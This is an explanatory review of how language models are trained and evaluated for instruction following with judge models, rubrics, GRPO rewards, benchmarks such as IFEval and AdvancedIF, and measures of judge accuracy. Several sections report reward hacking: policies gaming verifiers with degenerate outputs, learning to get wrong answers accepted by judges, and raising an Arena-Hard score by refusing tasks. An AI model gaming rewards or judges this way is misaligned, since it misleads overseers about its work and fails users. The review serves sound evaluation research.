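# Evaluating instruction following in language models trained by reinforcement learning from a judge

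## What is being measured, and how does training against a judge work?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce a response that meets the requirements in a prompt. For example, a shop owner might ask a chatbot to answer a customer who is angry about a late parcel. The reply must be under 200 words, contain three bullet points, and be warm but firm without sounding defensive. Several messages earlier, the owner also wrote that no reply may promise a delivery date, and that rule still applies. A few lines of code can count the words and bullets, but they can't determine whether the reply sounds defensive. The rule about dates is also harder to check than it looks, because "you'll have it before the weekend" makes the promise without naming a date.

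An automatic verifier is a program, such as a word counter, that decides without judgement whether a response meets a requirement. In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. Developers have had great success using automatic verifiers to set these rewards. In mathematics the verifier compares the final answer with a key, and in coding it runs tests. Tone can't be checked this way, so developers have a judge score or compare responses. The judge is either a language model or a reward model trained to output a score. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark and training method from Meta, calls its judge a "rubric verifier", but it is a language model and can misread a response in ways that a word counter cannot.

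### What counts as following an instruction

AdvancedIF illustrates the range of instructions a policy may have to follow. Within a single message, users specify a tone, character, audience, format or length, forbid some content, or attach conditions ("if X, then answer in this way"). Over several messages, the policy has to keep following a rule from the start of the conversation, revise the right version of a draft, or drop context that no longer applies. Other instructions are in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation.

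Instruction following is separate from factual accuracy. The reply to the customer could meet all five requirements and still blame the delay on a flood that never happened, while a truthful and graceful letter of 260 words, with no bullets, would fail. For this reason, He and colleagues told their prompt writers to avoid overlap with factual accuracy. Other schemes combine several qualities into one score. In UltraFeedback, which *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses as a baseline, a judge rates instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty separately from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the four. A policy could therefore lose a point on instruction following, gain one on helpfulness, and keep the same score.

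The distinction matters because much of the closest research on training against judges concerns medicine and science, where the grading criteria mostly describe what a good answer contains, whether or not the user asked for it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) wrote the hidden criteria into the prompt as explicit instructions. The untrained medical policy then scored 0.75 out of 1 with a panel of three strong judges, higher than any trained version scored without seeing the criteria. So the training in that study was largely about guessing unstated expectations. Its findings about judges and rewards can carry over to instruction following because the training method is the same, but the effect sizes may well differ.

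### From verdicts to a reward

To grade a response on many requirements, developers split the prompt into criteria, each a single requirement that the response either meets or fails. The list of criteria for a prompt is called its rubric, or checklist. In an example from He and colleagues, the rubric for a prompt about hikes in the Ozarks has seven criteria, including whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, lists them from shortest to longest, and replaces two trails from the previous turn. One response met six criteria and failed the one on headers, because its headers were bold but not italic or underlined.

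Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual way to turn such verdicts into a single number. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, and cₖ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not:

reward = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

In words, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A reward from an automatic verifier is the special case with one criterion, which a program checks. Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. For the shop owner's prompt, suppose that the two mechanical requirements weigh 0.5 each and the other three weigh 1 each, and that the policy has written four replies:

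| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 0.5 | met | met | met | met |
| Three bullet points | 0.5 | met | met | met | met |
| Warm but firm | 1 | met | failed | met | met |
| Not defensive | 1 | met | met | met | failed |
| No promised date | 1 | met | met | failed | failed |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.5** |

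With a weighted sum, a reply can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Reply C breaks a standing rule but scores the same as reply B, which has a fault in tone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of clinical consultation, identifies this as a weakness of the usual reward, because a policy that misses the one decision that matters can recover the points with easy additions.

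The strictest alternative, which He and colleagues adopted for their main runs, gives 1 to a response that meets every criterion and 0 to any other. Under that rule, reply A gets 1 and the other three get 0. The reward no longer distinguishes a near miss from a poor reply, but a response also can't make up for failing one criterion by meeting others.

Even a prohibition needs careful wording. "Do not sound defensive" can become a criterion with positive weight ("the reply does not sound defensive") or one with negative weight ("the reply sounds defensive"). With the negative version, the judge has to answer "no" for a good reply. The grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used includes several worked examples of this, presumably because judges get it backwards.

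### How the policy moves

Training repeats a loop many thousands of times. The policy receives a prompt and samples several responses; Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used 16. The judge receives the prompt, one response and the rubric. The policy is not given the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' setup, the judge grades all criteria in a single call and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each. The formula above combines the verdicts into a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with higher rewards more likely.

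The common algorithm for that last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Older methods trained a second model to predict how much reward a prompt should bring. GRPO does without it and compares each response with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

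The four replies have a mean score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, dividing by the number of responses as in the formula given by *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training judges. The advantages are then about +1.41 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.41 for D. (Dividing by one less than the number of responses, which is also common, would give ±1.22.) The algorithm raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in A and lowers that of every token in D. It does not single out D's defensive sentence, so D's three good bullet points also become less likely. It takes many prompts for training to separate the effect of the defensive phrasing from that of the text that happened to appear beside it.

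GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy and penalises drift from an earlier copy of it. Neither mechanism checks whether the reward was right. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that training methods of this family depend fully on the reward signal, although no one can guarantee that it is reliable.

Suppose the judge wrongly decides that reply D does not sound defensive. This is a false pass, a verdict that a criterion is met when it is not. D's reward rises to 0.75, and the advantages become +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the other three. D, the worst reply, now has the same advantage as B and C, and training discourages B and C, which were neutral before, even though the judge made no mistake about them. If the judge also gave D a false pass on the promised date, D's reward would reach 1.0 and the advantages would be +1 for A and D and −1 for B and C, so training would push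 the policy towards D as strongly as towards A, the best reply.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a general formula for the gap that GRPO acts on, as the sum of two terms. The first is the true gap between a response and its group. The second is the judge's error on that response minus its average error over the group. When the second term is about as large as the first, it can flip the sign of the advantage.

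An error that affects every reply in the group equally therefore cancels out, so a judge that is equally generous to all of them does not distort the ranking. But if the judge passes every reply on "not defensive", the model learns nothing about defensiveness from that criterion, because it adds the same amount to each reward and the subtraction removes it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this cancellation for a judge score that is constant within a group. The harmful errors are those that favour some replies over others, and an optimiser can readily find them.

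Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that advantages grow when the rewards in a group hardly vary. In the extreme case, if four replies deserve the same reward and the judge wrongly passes one of them on a single criterion, that reply gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the criterion carries most of the weight or almost none. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that comparing replies within a group also gives a failed reply a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's average. If three replies score 0.25 and one scores 0.5, training encourages the last one, though it fails half the rubric by weight.

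The same mistakes affect the all-or-nothing reward differently. A single false pass leaves reply D's reward at 0, because D still fails on the promised date, but it raises reply B's reward from 0 to 1, level with A. He and colleagues suspect that the all-or-nothing reward did better in their experiments partly because it is less sensitive to noise in individual verdicts, but they did not test that explanation.

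### What to ask the judge

Two methods are simpler than the criterion-by-criterion grading described above. The judge can score one response as a whole, say from 1 to 10, or read two responses and pick the better one. Picking between two responses without a rubric is called a holistic comparison. The judge doesn't have to use a scale consistently, but the verdict doesn't show which requirement decided it, or whether any did, since the judge may have picked a response because of its prose.

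Researchers mix these forms. Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of separate verdicts with having the judge read the whole rubric and return one score from 1 to 10. The single score worked best overall in their medical and science tests. With a single score, however, the weighing is left to the judge, and nobody can tell afterwards how much any one criterion, such as tone, counted.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* scores responses against a set of criteria and uses the scores to build preference pairs. For each criterion, the judge gives a response 25 scores from 0 to 100, which are averaged. Where a program can check the criterion exactly, its score of 0 or 100 is averaged with the judge's mean. A response that breaks the word limit but gets 90 from the judge therefore still scores 45 on that criterion. The weighted total across criteria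 determines which of two responses is preferred. The policy is then trained on these fixed pairs by direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Because the pairs come from the policy as it was before training, the judge doesn't score what the policy learns to write during training. This probably gives the policy less opportunity to learn which faults the judge misses.

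The form of the judge's answer also affects how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. It defines a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that do not. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times this gain. If a judge's scores are decisive for bullet points but hedged for defensiveness, bullet points will affect the reward more, even when both criteria have the same assigned weight.

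Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain reduced the share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, in a test with Mistral-7B as judge on a dataset with known labels. This was in part because rescaling also magnified the noise in the judge's least certain scores. With yes-or-no verdicts from the same judge, the share was only 31.4%, because such verdicts leave many responses tied. Fan and colleagues' results therefore give some reason to keep the judge's uncertainty in the reward, although the criteria's actual weights then differ from those stated in the rubric.

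### When the judge also supplies the evidence

Suppose that by the end of training, the average reward for prompts like the shop owner's has risen from 0.6 to 0.8. The replies may have become less defensive, but they may also have become better at seeming so to this judge. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. Testing on new prompts won't show whether this happened if the same judge grades the replies, because it will make the same mistakes. Yet the evidence of improvement often comes from the judge that supplied the reward, or one much like it.

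Gunjal and colleagues used one model, gpt-4o-mini, both to reward their medical policy and to grade it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They also reported results on multiple-choice science questions, where grading relies mostly on an answer key. In the study by He and colleagues, the training and test judges were different models but had the same grading prompt, so any looseness in its wording affects both the reward and the test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separated the two roles further, using Doubao-mini for the reward and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another developer, to grade the results. Mahmoud and colleagues partly separated the roles. They trained against OpenAI models and evaluated with a panel made up of a newer OpenAI model, one from Google and one from Anthropic.

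A different judge helps less than one might hope, because leading models tend to err on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this overlap on RewardBench, a test in which a judge must pick the better of two responses. The correlation of errors between leading models from different providers was 0.42, about as high as between two Gemini models from the same provider. A correlation of 0 would mean that one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's. Between a leading model and an open-weight model the correlation was 0.07, so the choice of the second judge matters a good deal. These figures are for choices between whole responses, and the correlation could be higher or lower for verdicts on a criterion such as "not defensive".

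Training against some judges can also make a policy better at getting wrong answers accepted by other judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a policy against a panel of three judges, then showed its answers to a fourth judge not used in the reward. The fourth judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 0.56 to 0.85, while the policy's true accuracy did not change. The researchers could detect this because their problems had known answers, unlike a request for a warm but firm tone.

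## What do automated instruction-following benchmarks score?

Developers usually describe the effect of training on a policy by reporting its benchmark scores before and after. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of grading the responses, and instruction-following benchmarks differ mainly in the grading. Some use a program, while others use a judge that either applies a rubric or compares whole responses. The same training run can appear to help under one method but not another, so it matters which method produced a reported gain.

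### Checking with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that tests only constraints a program can check. A constraint is a requirement added to a request, such as a word limit. IFEval has 25 types, including required or forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, JSON output, all capitals and no commas. To make its 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request, such as writing an essay. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

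The scoring program checks only whether a response meets the constraints, not whether it answers the request. For example, one prompt contains a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, an instruction to give the name, location and year, and a limit of 487 words. Only the word limit counts towards the score, so a model that replied "I don't know" would pass.

IFEval uses strict and loose scoring to decide whether a response meets a constraint. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it fails some responses that a person would accept. For example, if an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks used for bolding break the match. Loose scoring therefore tests the original response and the seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these.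 The response passes if at least one of the eight versions meets the constraint.

Loose scoring also checks a version of the response without its first line, to discard openings like "Sure, here it is:", but this can pass a response that should fail. Suppose the reply to the shop's customer is over the word limit at 210 words, 15 of them in an apology on the first line. The version without that line has 195 words and passes, although the customer would receive all 210. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

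IFEval also reports accuracy at two levels. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met. Each has a strict and a loose version, so a model gets four scores. In 2023, GPT-4's scores ranged from 76.9% (prompt-level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level, loose), so an IFEval score is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four it is.

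By 2025 many leading models, some with as few as two billion parameters, were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most of these models had overfitted to the benchmark's short list of constraints. They pointed to the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes making training data from IFEval's constraint types. Their alternative, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, such as writing every Nth word in French or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. These are added to 300 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot and that the researchers had kept out of public datasets.

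*STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, gives GPT-4.1 a strict prompt-level score of 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench. Overfitting to IFEval can't explain the whole gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose IFBench's constraints for their difficulty. One of their training experiments gives cleaner evidence of overfitting. They trained policies on IFEval's constraint types but changed the numbers, for example using limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test uses 1 to 20. These policies did worse on IFEval than policies trained with the test's numbers, so some of what training teaches is evidently tied to the exact form of the constraint.

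The choice between strict and loose scoring can matter even more on IFBench. *STAIF* reports that Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 tie at 39.7% under strict scoring, but under loose scoring Gemini 2.5 reaches 50.3% and DeepSeek-v3.2 only 43.5%.

A second benchmark from 2025 is also called IFBench, but it tests judges. An IFBench score for a reward model therefore probably comes from the second benchmark, and the two benchmarks' scores are unrelated.

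### Grading with a rubric

Another group of benchmarks splits each prompt into criteria and uses a judge to check at least some of them. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 criteria, each written as a yes-or-no question. GPT-4 answers the questions, and the score is the share of all 2,250 criteria that are met.

Splitting the prompt into separate questions seems to help human graders too. Three experts who graded the same responses both ways agreed more on the separate questions than on scores from 1 to 5. Some criteria are still vague. One prompt asks for a questionnaire that will help hotel guests write reviews, and Qin and colleagues concede that people would struggle to agree on what counts as "helpful". People would also struggle to agree on whether a response is "warm but firm".

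*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints to an instruction one at a time. "Recommend 5 films" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five constraints. Programs grade the questions with definite answers, and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones. GPT-4 is given every earlier version of the instruction to help it identify what each step added. One score counts the consecutive steps a model completes, starting from the first. On this score, GPT-4 averaged 3.3 and GPT-3.5 averaged 2.9. Some prompts are coding tasks or mathematical word problems, in which each step adds a detail about the situation, so a policy could also raise its score by getting better at reasoning.

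The instructions in ComplexBench have parts that depend on one another. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model must introduce the "Mona Lisa" in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The score accounts for these dependencies, so a response that follows the wrong branch isn't scored as if the criteria were independent. Programs check word counts and keywords because the researchers found that language models do this poorly. Many criteria concern helpfulness and factual accuracy, so the score also covers truthfulness, which He and colleagues tried to keep out of AdvancedIF.

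MultiChallenge tests models on multi-turn conversations. It has 273 prompts, each with its own human-written rubric. In tests by He and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 37.4% on MultiChallenge and 89.9% on IFEval.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | Grader | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 500 | 4.5 on average | GPT-4 | Share of criteria met |
| FollowBench | 820 | 1 to 5 | Programs and GPT-4 | Share of criteria met; share of responses meeting all |
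| ComplexBench | 1,150 | About 4 | Programs and GPT-4 | Share of criteria met, adjusted for dependencies |
| MultiChallenge | 273 | Separate rubric for each | o3-mini, in He and colleagues' tests | Average over prompts |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | 6 to 10 on average | o3-mini | Share of responses meeting all |

Researchers don't always use a benchmark's original grader. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for example, graded FollowBench responses with GPT-4o-mini, while Jiang and colleagues had used a version of GPT-4. Two papers can therefore report different FollowBench scores for the same responses.

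### How AdvancedIF works

AdvancedIF is the largest benchmark in the table, with 1,645 dialogues. People wrote both the instructions and the rubrics. For the multi-turn conversations, annotators from the data company Surge talked with a language model and then wrote a final instruction based on its replies. Each annotator also wrote up to 20 criteria for the response to that instruction, and reviewers checked the criteria in several rounds.

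The judge is o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It reads the conversation, the response and the rubric, then answers every question in the rubric and gives an overall yes or no. No program checks any of the criteria, even word counts. A response passes only if it meets every criterion, so one wrong answer can fail a good response.

The table gives the benchmark's three categories and the 2025 scores of three models with extended reasoning switched on:

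| Category | Dialogues | Criteria per dialogue | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in a single message | 402 | 7.44 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Instructions carried over several turns | 736 | 6.08 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| **Average of the three** | | | **77.9%** | **74.7%** | **63.8%** |

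These scores are out of date. By October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) were using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as judges in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, and models of that generation would probably do better. The pattern across categories may have lasted longer. Multi-turn conversations have the shortest rubrics, and so the fewest chances to fail, yet all three models did worse on them than on single messages. System prompts have the longest rubrics, which may partly explain their low scores.

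He et al. kept a prompt only if it had made a model fail in the final turn. This makes the benchmark harder and better at separating strong models, but its scores can't be used to estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, so GPT-5's score of 77.9% doesn't mean that it fails 22% of ordinary requests. The selection may also put some models at a disadvantage, since a model that shares the weaknesses of the one that failed would tend to score lower.

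Outsiders can rerun the test because Meta published the prompts, rubrics and evaluation script. The training method from the same paper is harder to reproduce. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, notes that Meta has not released the training data or the reinforcement learning code.

### Seven criteria out of eight

One InFoBench prompt asks for ten hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must be one sentence long and begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. The rubric has eight criteria, and Qin and colleagues count a criterion as met only if the response satisfies it completely. If one review runs to two sentences and everything else is right, the response fails the criterion on review length and meets seven of the eight.

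The response would score 87.5% on InFoBench but zero under AdvancedIF's rule, the same score an off-topic response would get.

FollowBench reports both kinds of score. Take m responses with n criteria each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if response i meets criterion j and 0 if not:

fractional score = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-or-nothing score = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product Πⱼ sᵢⱼ is 1 only when every criterion is met, so one failure reduces it to 0.

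The trade-off is the same as for rewards. The fractional score reflects partial progress, while under the all-or-nothing score, good bullet points can't make up for a promised delivery date. The all-or-nothing score doesn't depend on how finely the author divides the requirements. If the author splits "three bullet points of under ten words" into one criterion for the number and another for the length, the same responses pass, as long as the judge makes no mistakes. The fractional score changes because the bullet points now count twice.

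The score also depends on how the fractions are combined. InFoBench pools the criteria from all prompts, so prompts with more criteria have more influence. The 248 prompts in its "hard" set make up about half the benchmark but supply 69% of the criteria. If a model meets seven of eight criteria on one prompt and none of three on another, pooling gives 7/11, or 64%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 44%.

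All-or-nothing scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because a response has more ways to fail when the prompt has more criteria. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on rubrics from several benchmarks, counts 9.81 criteria per prompt in AdvancedIF's system-prompt category but 2.48 in SysBench, another test of system prompts.

The two scores can also rank models differently. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Qwen-Chat-14B met slightly more of the individual constraints than LLaMA2-Chat-13B (57.3% against 56.4%), but fewer of its responses met every constraint (47.3% against 49.2%).

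Yoon and colleagues provide the most informative comparison for judging a training run. They used the single-message part of AdvancedIF to test an open model, Tülu 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning on constraints that a program can check. Before training, the model met 70.4% of the criteria, and 27.7% of its responses met all of them. If failures had fallen at random across responses with seven or eight criteria each, only about 7% of responses would have met all of their criteria, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the responses.

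After training, the all-or-nothing score rose by less than a point to 28.4%, a change smaller than the variation between runs. The share of criteria met fell to 65.6%, a drop well outside that variation. Reporting only the all-or-nothing score would suggest that training had made no difference, even though the policy was failing more of what users had asked for.

The training reward can also favour one score over another. He et al. suggest that their all-or-nothing reward did best on AdvancedIF partly because the benchmark also uses all-or-nothing scoring.

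### Comparing whole responses

Arena-Hard compares pairs of responses instead of using rubrics. Its original version has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. A judge compares the tested model's response with one from a fixed baseline model and decides which is better and whether the difference is large or small. It makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because judges tend to favour a response for its position. The score is a win rate calculated from these verdicts, and 50% means the judge rates the model level with the baseline.

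Judges also tend to favour long responses with a lot of formatting. Arena-Hard tries to correct for this with style control, a regression that separates the effect of the model from the effect of the style:

log-odds of a win = model's strength − baseline's strength + Σ γₖ × (difference in style feature k)

The style features are the length of the response and the amount of formatting, such as headers, lists and bold text. The regression uses the comparisons to estimate each γₖ, which measures how much feature k influences the judge. The model's adjusted score depends only on its strength, as if the two responses had matched in style.

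This correction doesn't suit instruction following well. When the shop owner asks for three bullet points and fewer than 200 words, length and formatting are part of the task, but the regression makes the same adjustment whether or not the prompt mentions them. It also doesn't adjust for features it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone. One policy trained against a judge reached a high Arena-Hard score by refusing tasks.

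A judge may prefer one response over another for reasons that have little to do with the instructions. AlpacaEval, much like Arena-Hard, has a judge compare a model's responses with a baseline's. Jiang and colleagues found that WizardLM-13B scored higher than GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval (89.2 to 86.3) but completed fewer steps in a row on FollowBench (2.2 to 2.9).

They also had three experts decide whether each of 100 responses met all of its constraints. When a judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10, with scores above 5 counted as a pass, the result matched the experts' majority verdict 67% of the time. When the judge checked the constraints one by one, agreement rose to 88%. The sample is small, but it suggests that rating overall quality is a poor substitute for checking the constraints.

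### Do gains on checkable constraints carry over?

Tests that need no judge are attractive, and people rely on them. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that compares models, measures instruction following with IFBench alone. Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, acknowledge that many of the constraints users set cannot easily be checked, and that the ones in their benchmark can seem contrived. Neither IFEval nor IFBench would be much use for evaluating a policy trained to be warm but firm, unless learning to meet word limits also helped it with tone.

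The evidence so far suggests that training a model to score higher on these benchmarks often doesn't make its responses better overall. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tülu 3 8B with automatic verifiers and raised its score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one of their examples of such training going too far, the prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The response repeats the keywords in bold over and over and doesn't answer the question.

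Current models do this too. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and told it to include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks from the verifier. Three judges gave the reply an average of 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint. Across the frontier models tested, higher IFBench scores tended to go with lower quality ratings.

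Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, since nobody can write a good explanation whose every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. A comparison by Yoon and colleagues helps separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of training. They trained five versions of small open models with verifier rewards. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, and the constraints can't explain that drop because they were the same both times.

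Yoon and colleagues then tested the same five policies on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, using nine scores per policy. Training with verifiers improved only 14 of the 45 scores. On ComplexBench, format scores rose for four of the five policies, but scores on semantic criteria, which cover topic, style and sentiment, fell for all five. Of everything measured in these results, those criteria are the closest to the shop owner's request about tone.

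Yoon and colleagues also tried a reward that adds a bonus when the response remains a plausible answer to the request without its constraints, measured by how likely the original model would be to write that response. This version improved 40 of the 45 scores, though it raised IFBench scores by less. So the constraints themselves may not be the problem, since practice with word limits and keywords can help with other instructions if the policy is also rewarded for answering the question.

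Another option is to add a judge. *VerIF* (2025) describes a training method in which programs check some constraints and a judge checks the others. A policy trained with both scored 72% on CFBench, a set of Chinese prompts with rubrics. It scored 73% without the programs but only 59% without the judge. Removing the judge lowered the score slightly more than removing the programs even on IFEval, where programs do all the grading. The score there fell from 84.5% to 74.7% without the judge and to 76.2% without the programs.

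Most of the evidence against relying on program-checked scores comes from judges. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality in Yoon and colleagues' training experiments, and the rubric benchmarks use judges for anything a program can't count. People might rate the same responses more harshly or more leniently. An answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is clearly bad even without a judge, but conclusions about smaller differences in tone or style depend on how accurate the judge's verdicts are.

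## How often is a judge model right about whether an instruction was followed?

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by having people label a set of responses and counting how often the judge agrees with them. A bad judge can score well on this measure because modern models do most of what a prompt asks. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected responses that follow 74.6% of their constraints, so a judge that always answered "followed" would be right 74.6% of the time without finding any violations.

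### Measures of agreement

Several common measures detect such a judge. The table compares two judges on 1,000 verdicts in the same proportions, so that people consider 746 constraints followed and 254 violated. One judge always answers "followed", and the other finds 152 of the 254 violations and raises 37 false alarms.

| Measure | Always answers "followed" | Finds 152 violations, raises 37 false alarms |
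|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 86.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| F1 for "followed" | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| F1 for "violated" | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.60 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of followed constraints that the judge passes and the share of violated constraints that it catches. The second judge passes 95.0% of followed constraints and catches 59.8% of violated ones, so its balanced accuracy is 77.4%. Random guessing would score about 50%.

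F1 measures how well a judge identifies one kind of case:

F1 = 2 × correct finds / (2 × correct finds + false alarms + misses)

The second judge's F1 for "violated" is 304 / (304 + 37 + 102), or 0.69. Its F1 for "followed" is 0.91, only slightly above the 0.85 of the judge that finds no violations. The F1 for "violated" is therefore more informative when most constraints are followed.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

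kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second judge answers "followed" 81.1% of the time. If it answered at random in that proportion, it would still agree with people on 65.3% of constraints. It actually agrees on 86.1%, so its kappa is (0.861 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement.

The choice of measure makes a large difference in practice. Norman (2026) and two co-authors collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including leading models as of April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement. This means that a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.5 can describe the same judge. A gap like that doesn't prove that a judge is poor, since the second judge in the table has a gap of 26 points.

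Kendall's tau measures how well a judge ranks responses. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four responses form six pairs, so a judge that gets one pair wrong scores (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a fully reversed one scores −1. Tau-b, the version in IF-RewardBench, also adjusts for ties. Of these measures, tau is the most relevant to GRPO, because GRPO also depends on how responses compare.

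### How close judges come to people

IF-RewardBench, which shares some creators with ComplexBench, has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. The instructions average 5.4 constraints each and cover single messages, longer conversations and system prompts. A single model wrote all the responses to each instruction, so that they would differ more in how well they followed it than in general writing style.

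The researchers checked constraints with a program where possible. For the rest, they recruited 22 annotators, with two independently labelling each response, one constraint at a time. An inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. Before any discussion, the trained annotators agreed on 92% of labels, with a kappa of 0.67.

The researchers then ranked one response above another only if it was at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Of the shop owner's four replies, A ranks above the other three, and C ranks above D because both promise a date but only D sounds defensive. B, which fails on warmth, can't be ranked against C or D. Two annotators reviewed each pair, and the researchers kept the 71.2% on which both agreed. The pairs they removed included some in which both responses broke a constraint but one broke it less badly, and some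 in which the less obedient response was better written. A judge used in training has to compare such pairs too, so the benchmark may somewhat overstate how well judges would do in training.

The table shows how well judges did when they checked each constraint on a list and when they compared whole responses in pairs. The human scores come from people who had no part in building the dataset.

| Judge | F1 for "followed" | F1 for "violated" | Tau, constraint list | Tau, whole responses |
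|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.609 would mean that Gemini 3 Pro ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for people. The main weakness is finding violations. Gemini 3 Pro's two F1 scores are almost the same as those of the second judge in the earlier example, which missed 40% of violations. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro missed roughly the same share, though the estimate is approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each instruction. By the same method, people missed about a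 third. Qwen 3 32B's F1 score for "followed" is no higher than that of a judge that never reports a violation.

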